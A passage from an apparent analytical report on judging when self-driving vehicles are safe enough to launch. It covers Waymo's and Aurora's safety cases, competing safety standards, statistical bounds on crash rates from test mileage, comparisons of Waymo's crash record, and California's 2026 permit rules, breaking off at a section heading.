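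Waymo publishes its criteria without the numerical targets, so readers can see that the criteria are sensible but not what results would satisfy them. Waymo argues that industry and regulators should first settle which measurements to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks together. Its paper *Safe to Deploy* (2025) points out that the industry has no consensus on how to demonstrate readiness and that no other company had published this much detail. Both points are fair, and some of Waymo's other papers explain how it sets particular benchmarks, but Waymo could still publish its current targets as provisional ones.

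### Aurora's safety case

Aurora has published the top levels of its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle is safe in normal driving, when something fails, and under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company corrects safety problems as it finds them and that it is trustworthy.

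Aurora then selects the claims that apply to a particular vehicle and use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for driving with an operator on board and almost 500 without one. Removing the operator eliminates claims about the operator's training and ability to take over, but adds at least 300 others. For each claim, staff first define what would satisfy it. Teams then gather the evidence, and safety case leads decide whether it is enough or ask for more. Aurora wants both evidence about the product, such as a test result, and evidence that people produced the result with enough rigor and independence.

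Aurora measured its progress on the Dallas–Houston case as a weighted percentage of completeness across all claims. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* reported 97 percent in October 2024, and its *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* reported 99 percent at the end of January 2025. Aurora still could not launch, because its rule was to complete the case first.

Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, reviews each release and can ask for more work, impose restrictions or postpone it. Chris Urmson, the chief executive, is accountable for the result. If a requirement fails its test, the board may have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept the risk, so a completed safety case may include risks that executives knowingly accepted. The release process also covers customers' needs and business and legal questions, which executives have to weigh somewhere. Outsiders would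 benefit from knowing which risks the board accepted and why, but Aurora does not publish that list.

### Four answers to "safe enough"

A company needs to decide how much harm it will accept before it can set a passing score for any test. ISO 21448 calls this limit the acceptance criterion, and it calls the test result that would support a claim of meeting the limit the validation target. "No more pedestrian injuries per mile than human drivers cause" would be an acceptance criterion, and "Avoid a collision in 490 of these 500 crosswalk simulations" could be one of its validation targets. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several starting benchmarks for the limit, including human crash statistics, the record of comparable systems, and whether further reductions in risk are feasible.

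Companies most often tell the public that their vehicles are safer than the average driver. Engineers call a net reduction in harm a positive risk balance. This standard is relatively easy to express as a number, but the average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a vehicle can beat the average and still be less safe than a sober, rested and attentive driver.

European rules instead compare the automated vehicle with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". UN Regulation 157 refers to a "skilled and attentive human driver", and British law uses similar language. This excludes drunk drivers from the benchmark, but no country keeps crash statistics for careful drivers only. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses having expert assessors judge human drivers during real sessions to find the ranges of behavior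 that count as competent. Regulators would need far more of these sessions to cover the many kinds of scenario and Europe's different driving cultures. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead proposes scoring an ADS on a list of behaviors, and rejects national collision statistics as a basis for the regulatory target.

An alert-driver model such as NIEON is precise enough to run on a computer. It is better than any real driver in some respects, because it always watches the road. It also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the best result, while a human has to choose one. Kusano and colleagues therefore don't expect the ADS to beat it in every variation. The comparison is demanding, but it covers only reactions to other people's surprising actions.

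The broadest standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The US federal road safety agency can demand a recall over a defect that poses such a risk, regardless of the vehicle's average safety record. A board applying this standard can consider who suffers the harm and whether the company could have prevented it. The standard sets no numerical threshold, so two honest boards could disagree about the same vehicle.

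The standards can lead to different conclusions, as an invented case shows. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 serious injuries per 100 million miles, 80 to people in vehicles and 20 to pedestrians. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet causes 40 to people in vehicles and 30 to pedestrians. The fleet's total is 30 percent lower, but it injures 50 percent more pedestrians. Engineers trace the increase to a single fault that sometimes makes the cars turn into a crosswalk when a parked van partly hides the person crossing.

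| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Pass | 70 serious injuries instead of 100 |
| Careful and competent driver | Fail | Such a driver would slow down and look past the van |
| Alert-driver model | Could pass | The tests cover conflicts that others start, and here the robotaxi starts it |
| No unreasonable risk | Probably fail | A known and correctable fault endangers pedestrians |

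Koopman argues in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a vehicle can be safer than human drivers on average and still pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, relied mainly on this average comparison, called positive risk balance, when they promoted their safety. Such claims often presume that a better average also means no unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that UN and EU rules also take human driving as their baseline but leave unclear how a company should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

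Waymo replies that it need not choose between averages and individual events because it uses both. Its criteria support this. The review of vulnerable road users should catch the crosswalk fault, and Favarò and colleagues warn that averages can conceal poor performance in single scenarios. The remaining dispute is over how much a bad result for pedestrians counts against a good total, which depends on targets Waymo has not published.

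A supporter of release could answer that the imagined fleet prevents 30 serious injuries over every 100 million miles, so a delay also hurts people. That argument is strongest if the fault would take years to fix. If engineers can fix it in a month, or route the cars away from those turns in the meantime, the company can get most of the benefit without exposing pedestrians to the fault.

### Signs of a premature decision

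The clearest warning sign is a passing score that changes after the results arrive. Waymo and Aurora both define success in advance, so a late revision should come with a written reason and a new review. A burst of completed claims just before an announced launch also deserves attention. It may mean that months of work finished at about the same time, or that the board has started to accept risks it had meant to remove. The number of accepted risks would help distinguish the two.

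A public launch date puts pressure on a company but doesn't prove that the company rushed the decision. Aurora's last postponement, from the end of 2024 to April 2025, suggests that its gate could still stop a launch.

Engineers may assume that their best test results apply to the vehicle being deployed, even though they collected them with older software, different sensors or a safety driver's help. Hardware can also be unfinished when the driving software is ready. Aurora had already completed its safety case when Paccar objected to the truck's prototype parts, so a supplier's written consent would have been useful evidence to require beforehand.

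A company that takes the safety driver out of the vehicle may only have moved that person elsewhere, as Tesla may have done with its following cars. Frequent help from remote or roadside staff can also hide how much the vehicles still depend on people. In October 2024, just over 80 percent of Aurora's loads between Dallas and Houston needed no on-site support, and the company expected about 90 percent at launch. That would still leave about one load in ten needing someone to reach the truck, so response crews had to be ready by then.

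A cautious company also keeps its first driverless deployment small in case its safety prediction is wrong. Aurora reduced its crews from two operators to one, planned a driverless run with an empty truck, and then began customer deliveries with a single vehicle. FleetOwner reported that Aurora had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver when it announced the service, a handful of trips between Dallas and Houston. That distance could reveal an obvious fault but was too short to confirm a low crash rate.

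## How much driving evidence a stage needs

A company has to work out how many miles it needs to tell a very safe vehicle from a fairly dangerous one before it treats a distance such as Aurora's first 1,200 driverless miles as evidence.

### The 3/n rule

Let r be the rate of some event per mile, for example a crash that the police would record. If r stays constant and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − r)^n. For small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

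e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

California sets minimum test distances for its permits, and 50,000 miles is a useful distance to consider. With no events in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the event rate is 3/50,000, or one event per 16,700 miles. With no events in 100,000 miles, it is one per 33,300 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody can tell that from the mileage alone.

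Human drivers do much better than either bound. According to Waymo's summary of national data for 2022, about 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or one every 300,000 miles. After 100,000 miles without a crash, a company still could not rule out that its cars crash nine times as often as human drivers do.

The rule also assumes that the company fixed the distance in advance. If it resets the counter after every crash and waits for 50,000 crash-free miles, a car that averages one crash every 16,700 miles will eventually pass, after about 20 attempts on average. A valid count includes every crash, which raises the bound to about 4.7/n with one crash and 6.3/n with two.

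The table applies the rule to current rates for human drivers. The national death rate comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and the serious-injury rate is Waymo's benchmark for the areas it serves. The other rates come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. These rates cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and exclude freeways.

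| Event | Human rate | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 |
| Vehicle in a crash with a nonfatal injury | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million |
| Vehicle in a crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million |
| Death, nationwide | 1.34 per 100 million miles | 224 million |

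Most of these rates count vehicles, so a crash between two cars counts twice. Published statistics often count crashes instead. In 2022, the national rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate counts its vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

### Why nobody can test for fatal crashes before launch

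In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they divided ln 20 by the rate and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

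A lower standard of proof helps less than it seems to. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. Applying that standard to a fleet would cut the required distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

Measuring the death rate takes more driving than putting an upper limit on it. The random error in a count of x deaths is about the square root of x, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the public uses the vehicles.

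They assumed a system that never changes and, because they had Level 5 vehicles in mind, roads that match the national average. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, defended their conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. Aviation engineers worried about the same difficulty decades earlier. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, discussed the requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which no test program can demonstrate.

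### The chance of getting through the next stage

At a stage gate, a company only needs to know how likely its vehicles are to complete the next stage, which may be short, without an event.

Start by treating every possible rate r as equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. After n clean miles, high rates have become implausible, and the probability density of each rate is n·e^(−rn). For any given rate, the chance of another m clean miles is e^(−rm). Averaging over all the rates gives:

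∫ n·e^(−rn)·e^(−rm) dr = n/(n + m), with r running from zero to infinity

If a fleet has driven 1 million miles without an event and the next stage doubles its total, the chance of no event during that stage is 1 million divided by 2 million, or 50 percent. With the same record, a stage that adds only a ninth to the total, about 111,000 miles, has a 90 percent chance of no event.

Smaller steps make the expansion safer only if the company stops when an event occurs. Seven steps that each add a ninth to the total mileage slightly more than double it, and the chance of finishing all seven without an event is 0.9^7, or 48 percent. A company that doubles its mileage regardless of events should expect one event on average, because the unlucky cases include several. If it halts at the first event, the average falls to one half. It also learns about the problem while it has fewer cars to recall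 and fewer customers who depend on them.

Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 271.3 million by June 2026. For any kind of event that had never happened in the first 127 million miles, the formula gives a 47 percent chance that it would not happen in the next nine months either. Waymo added about 50 million miles in one quarter in the spring of 2026, judging by the March total in Waymo (2026). At that pace its total grows by a ninth in under eight weeks, so a gate at every ninth would mean a review roughly every other month.

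A flat prior is harsh on a company that has done its engineering well, because the result depends only on miles driven and not on simulation, track tests or a safety case.

### Adding confidence from before the drive

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) presents a way to give some of that credit without guessing a complete prior. An assessor supplies only the probability that the self-driving functions have no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The calculation uses the worst case for the rest of the prior. It gives a minimum level of confidence that the next period will be free of mishaps, with the length of that period expressed as a multiple of the driving already done.

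The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. Imagine 100 systems, of which 82 have no fault. Each of the other 18 has a 47.5 percent chance of surviving one block of driving. About 90.6 systems survive the first block, and about 86.1 also survive a second block of the same length. So a system that has survived the first block has a 95 percent chance of surviving the next.

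| Next period compared with past driving | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With a flat prior, doubling the total miles had an even chance of success. An assessor who starts 82 percent sure gets a 95 percent chance for the same step, and all of the improvement comes from that initial belief. In the bottom row, the miles contribute almost nothing, so a company planning a hundredfold expansion is relying almost entirely on what it believed before it started.

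The method can also convert mileage into operating time. Suppose the assessor's confidence supports five times as much future driving as the fleet has already done. Two months of driving by a pilot fleet of constant size would then support the remaining ten months of the year. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the fleet reaches the mileage limit sooner, and a year of clean driving supports only about another year and a half of operation. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years before production starts at ten a month, which cuts the period covered from ten years to ten months. If production started at three a month for the first year, the period covered would be about 15 months.

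Bishop and colleagues consider a zero chance of mishap plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a closed mine, but they do not expect it for Level 5 consumer cars. A robotaxi in a busy city is closer to the consumer car. For such vehicles, they accept confidence that the mishap rate is very low instead, but this works only for a short early period. In their example, a decision maker is 80 percent sure that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometers and wants a 90 percent chance of a trial without accidents. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. Those 13 car-months support 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The approximation becomes unreliable after about 100 car-months.

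The method also requires that mishaps be independent, that the vehicle and its use stay the same, and that no mishap has happened yet. A single mishap invalidates the assumption that the vehicle is fault-free, along with all the confidence based on it. Bishop and colleagues think discarding that confidence is right early on, when one serious accident would be alarming, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its safety record is acceptable, and its safety then needs to be assessed with ordinary crash statistics.

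The prior confidence is the least certain input. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of one in 10 million flights, and the other 10 percent have a rate of one in 100. The risk on a new model would then be about one accident in 1,000 flights, almost all of it from the models that the certifiers got wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where failed assessments had serious consequences. An executive who claims 92 percent confidence in an ADS should be able to name past projects where such judgments proved right about nine times in ten.

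### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven enough miles to analyze most kinds of crash with ordinary statistics. Its comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

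The published differences imply the crash counts below. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
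| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain these large reductions, which vary by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where the benchmark predicts 404, a 96 percent reduction. The reduction for rear-end crashes was 48 percent. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one, but the top row includes deaths.

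The IIHS reached a similar overall result with a different method. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal road safety agency between 2021 and 2024, and excluded those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred with a person driving. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the ratio is 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

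Some of the breakdowns are much less certain. The ratio for crashes involving cyclists was 1.19, but it is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's newer and longer record, injury crashes with cyclists are 86 percent below the benchmark. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent above the human rate, based on only two crashes.

Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to dense districts, whereas the IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about half the IIHS figure, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because the IIHS figure leaves out unreported crashes. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore secure, but "90 percent fewer"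 in San Francisco depends heavily on Waymo's adjustments.

According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90 percent fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo took part in the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

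*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes these vehicles have. This requires no mileage figures, so Jang could include every company. The paper draws on 2,450 reported incidents and compares those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes where a turning car crosses another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that it was hit, whereas the two numbers are equal among human drivers.

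Jang also measured a bias that favors driverless fleets. About half of the driverless vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, which accounts for around 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell as much as injury crashes. That is good evidence for the size of Waymo's overall reduction, but injury figures still make a fleet that often drives empty look safer than it is.

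All these studies rely on the companies' own reports. When Jang had a language model read the companies' crash narratives, its readings tended to follow their framing, and it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the coded contact points showed the automated vehicle hitting the other vehicle. The lack of mileage data is a bigger problem. The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage, and Waymo's record cannot support a decision about Tesla or Zoox.

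### What breaks the inference

**Software updates.** The calculations so far assume that the next stage uses the same software that drove the earlier miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it says, smaller groups would have less statistical power. It reported earlier in the year that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a single release could gather the 14 million miles needed to assess serious injuries in under a month. A fleet of 60 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need more than six years. Smaller companies therefore have to carry evidence over from old versions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for doing this when there is reason to believe that a change is an improvement. The old miles cannot support that belief, so the company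 has to test the new version.

**Easier roads.** A million miles without a crash may include only 20,000 in rain. The upper bound on the crash rate in rain is then 3/20,000, or about one crash per 6,700 miles. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so its 95 percent reduction is not evidence of how safely its cars drive on them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to measure how much this affects the comparison. Quartz (2026) reported a related reservation among analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because human crash rates are higher late at night and the benchmark does not adjust for how much Waymo drives then.

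Federal researchers estimate that people do not report about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Companies with automated vehicles must report even minor crashes, so a raw comparison with human drivers makes the vehicles look worse than they are. Too large a correction makes them look better than they are. Waymo corrects only its any-injury benchmark. Without that correction, its 82 percent reduction in any-injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, but a reduction of 10 or 20 percent might disappear.

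**Failures that the whole fleet shares.** One driver's mistake is weak evidence of what the next driver will do, but the cars in a fleet run the same software. Waymo's repeated errors in construction zones are consistent with a weakness shared by every car. Some triggers, such as a bad map update or a citywide power cut, could affect hundreds of cars at once. The relevant exposure for these events is time. After five years without one, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6 events per year, or one every 20 months. Adding cars doesn't lower that bound, and it increases the harm when an event occurs.

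### Disengagement counts

Companies and journalists often count disengagements instead of crashes because disengagements happen often enough to add up within weeks. Bishop and colleagues list them among the proxy measures whose relation to safety is still unsettled.

A lower disengagement rate doesn't always mean safer cars. Suppose Company A's safety drivers take over every 1,000 miles, and one takeover in 100 prevents a crash. Without those takeovers, its cars would crash about every 100,000 miles. Company B's drivers take over every 10,000 miles, but one takeover in five prevents a crash, so its cars would crash every 50,000 miles. B's cars would crash twice as often as A's despite having a tenth as many disengagements per mile.

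The disengagement count also depends on the safety drivers and the routes. A company can lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, by testing on quiet roads, or by programming the ADS to keep trying when it is confused. Companies have more reason to do these things if they publish their counts or a regulator sets a target. A company with a lower count may have drivers who are slower to intervene, which can cause a crash.

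Disengagements are still useful within one company, when routes and driver instructions stay the same, because each one points engineers to a possible fault. They can also correct the mileage evidence. Suppose a company reports 50,000 test miles without a crash, but replays indicate that two takeovers each prevented one. Counting those two events raises the upper bound on the crash rate from one per 16,700 miles to one per 7,900.

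## California's permits, stage by stage

In California, a robotaxi company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. That distance is far too short to establish a crash rate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead bases its decision on a large file of documents, which grows over three permits: testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment.

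The current rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to the inspection company TÜV Rheinland's *USA*. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 covers deployment, meaning operation outside a testing program. The rules ended a ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company also needs permits from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers for hire.

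### Which miles count

A mile counts only if the ADS drives it on a public road, and the company must accumulate these miles throughout the ODD it is applying for. The table gives the minimum mileage for each application.

| Application | Cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver, at least 100,000 of them in California |
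| Wider driverless testing | 25,000 with a test driver | 250,000 with a test driver, at least 50,000 of them in California |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 driverless | 500,000 with a test driver and 500,000 driverless, at least 100,000 of each in California |
| Wider deployment | 25,000, with or without a test driver | 250,000, with or without a test driver, including at least 50,000 driverless in California |

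A heavy truck here is any vehicle of at least 10,001 pounds that mainly carries goods. Low-speed vehicles, whose top speed is between 20 and 25 miles per hour, need only 10,000 miles at each step. For deploying a Level 3 car, which still needs a person in the driver's seat, 50,000 miles with a test driver are enough.

### Testing with a driver

Before its first test on public roads, a company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble each ODD and conclude that they are safe to operate there. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds. The application costs $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles and 20 test drivers.

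The DMV requires test drivers to have held a license for three years, with at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. They must also have gone ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. The company must train them in defensive driving and in the limits of its system.

Even at this stage, the company must describe its safety case and explain the evidence in five areas: faults, gaps in the design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV also lists 14 topics, four of which apply only once there is no driver.

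| Permits | Topics in the safety case |
|---|---|
| All three | Intended use; system design; integration with the base vehicle; testing; communication between people and the vehicle; safety management; fleet maintenance; incident response; procedures after a crash; cybersecurity |
| Driverless testing and deployment | ODD; remote operations; encounters with first responders; misuse |

For some of these topics, the company must give specific facts. Under remote operations, for instance, it must state the average and maximum delay on the link between the vehicle and its remote staff, and explain how it tested that the service still works with those delays. If a topic doesn't apply, the company must justify leaving it out.

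Once testing starts, the company reports monthly on its miles, hard braking and the system failures that made a test driver take over. Braking counts as hard when the ADS slows the vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), decelerating at more than roughly half the acceleration of gravity for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The company also sends the DMV a copy of each federal report on a crash in California. Most of the monthly reports became compulsory in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect.

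The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete, but no deadline for evaluating it. The DMV must issue the permit if the application is sufficient and meets every requirement. It may refuse if it finds that the vehicles would pose an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury. A testing permit lasts two years.

The public may ride in test vehicles, with or without a test driver on board, but only free of charge. The ban on payment refers only to rides, so a truck developer can apparently charge for carrying freight throughout testing.

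### Driverless testing

The company must keep its first permit valid while it holds the second, so it can always put test drivers back. It must certify that its ADS is Level 4 or 5, and describe the conditions in which the ADS cannot drive reliably and how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. It must also notify the local authorities in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of vehicles, but the rules do not require their consent.

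The requirements for remote staff depend on what they do. A remote driver needs an individual permit and a driving record as clean as a test driver's. A remote assistant, who only advises the ADS, needs a driver's license and training for each kind of request. Both must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there. The company must explain how it works out how many assistants it needs, but the DMV sets no minimum ratio of assistants to vehicles.

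First responders gain several things that a human driver would otherwise have provided. The company publishes a plan that explains how to approach the vehicle, cut its power, free its passengers and tow it, and it reviews the plan at least once a year. It also offers regular training. Since July 1, 2026, companies with vehicles under 10,001 pounds have had to meet these further conditions:

- Staff who can see the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
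- A firefighter or police officer beside the vehicle can reach the same staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- The staff can immobilize the vehicle, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it.
- When officials send a message to keep an area clear, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

Heavy trucks also need the telephone line, plus a description of how they behave at a roadside inspection. The two-minute rule does not apply to them.

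Police can also write a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent.

Companies operating driverless vehicles report immobilizations every month instead of takeovers. An immobilization is a stop in a travel lane after which the ADS cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, in person or remotely. The report includes the length of the stop and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or got stuck near others from the same fleet. The definition may not cover a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues on a remote assistant's advice, even though it delays the people behind it just as long.

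### Deployment

A company applying for a deployment permit must submit a record of its driverless miles, an updated safety case and a year of data on crashes, hard braking and immobilizations. It must certify that each vehicle stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and meets industry standards for cybersecurity, and that its own tests have satisfied it that the vehicles are safe. It signs the submitted plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The company's duties regarding remote staff and first responders still apply, and it must show separate proof that it can pay for damage caused by deployed vehicles.

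The DMV requires the company to have submitted everything on the list and to have done enough testing "to satisfy the department" that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. The same broad standard appears in ISO 26262 and in federal recall law, and the DMV attaches no number to it. The rules do not provide for a state driving test. DMV staff judge what the company has submitted, and they can ask for more information and consult outside experts. At this stage it is therefore hard to distinguish a very safe car from a very well-prepared application, so the reports that follow matter a great deal.

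After deployment, the company files those reports on miles and immobilizations every quarter instead of every month, and it no longer routinely reports hard braking. A city learns how many cars a company is testing on its streets, but the deployment notice to local authorities omits the number of vehicles, which is likely to be much larger. Unlike a testing permit, a deployment permit has no expiry date.

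### A robotaxi company

Suppose a company has 20 cars and each drives 100 miles a day with the ADS on. Together they cover 2,000 miles a day.

1. With test drivers on board, the cars reach 50,000 miles in 25 days. The company applies for driverless testing.
2. With that permit, the cars drive another 50,000 miles without anyone in the driver's seat, which takes 25 more days. The company applies for deployment.
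3. After it has opened on city streets, the company wants to add freeways. It needs 25,000 more miles, or about 13 days.

The company has driven 125,000 miles in about nine weeks and paid the DMV $13,850 in application fees. The DMV's review of the deployment application alone could take longer than all of the driving. The DMV has 30 business days to decide whether the application is complete, then another 30 to ask for corrections, and it must wait 30 days after giving public notice before it can approve a driverless service.

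The company may drive all 25,000 miles for the freeway amendment with test drivers. To test without a driver on freeways, it would have to widen its driverless testing permit, which also takes 25,000 miles with a test driver. It can instead use those miles to apply directly for deployment. The mileage rule would therefore allow a car to carry the public on a freeway before it had driven on one without a test driver in California. The DMV could still refuse or ask for more evidence.

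### A truck developer

A hypothetical truck developer runs four trucks in California and 16 in Texas, each driving 500 miles a day. In 50 days, with test drivers aboard, they cover 100,000 miles in California and 400,000 in Texas, exactly enough for the developer to apply for driverless testing. It must then cover the same distances again without drivers before it can apply for deployment. The two phases total a million miles over 100 days of driving, and at least 200,000 of those miles must be in California. Aurora's 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 would not have completed one phase.

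The Texas miles count only if the ODD there is the same as the one in California or comparable to it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, calls two ODDs comparable if they have similar types of road, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings. A flat Texas interstate is probably comparable to Interstate 5 through the Central Valley, but hardly to the steep grades between the valley and Los Angeles. The developer must also submit the same data on failures, crashes and hard braking that it would for California. Since the summary covers testing in the year before the application, older miles may not count.

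The text doesn't make clear whether miles driven in Texas count. It refers to miles driven "with a valid Drivered Testing Permit", but a California permit has no force in Texas. If the DMV counts only miles driven after it issued the permit, Aurora and Kodiak, which received theirs in August 2026, started from zero.

A new freight corridor is harder to add than a new robotaxi district. The developer needs 250,000 miles with test drivers to extend its driverless testing. It then needs 250,000 miles for the deployment amendment, including at least 50,000 driverless miles in California. The total is 300,000 miles if the DMV lets the supervised miles count toward both applications, and 500,000 if it doesn't.

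No matter how many miles a developer drives, the rules exclude oversize loads, household moves, bulk liquids that require a tanker endorsement and hazardous materials that require a warning placard. Trucks must keep to routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations.

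### Changes that need an amendment

A company with a deployment permit needs an approved amendment before it changes the SAE level, adds a road type, area or vehicle model, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, removes a restriction such as one on driving in fog, or changes its days or hours of operation. The same seven changes require a modification of a driverless testing permit. The fee is $3,275 for deployment and $70 for testing.

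The list does not include new software, although an update can change how every car in the fleet drives. The omission is defensible because requiring approval for each update would delay repairs, but it means the DMV may be relying on evidence about a version no longer in use. A company can also add vehicles without an amendment, although it must file a form if it is still testing driverless cars.

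An amendment requires the same minimum of 25,000 miles whether a robotaxi company wants to run for one more hour in the evening or enter freeways at 65 miles per hour. Because the minimum applies to each application rather than each change, the company has a reason to submit several changes together, although that makes any new problem harder to trace.

### Permits for carrying passengers

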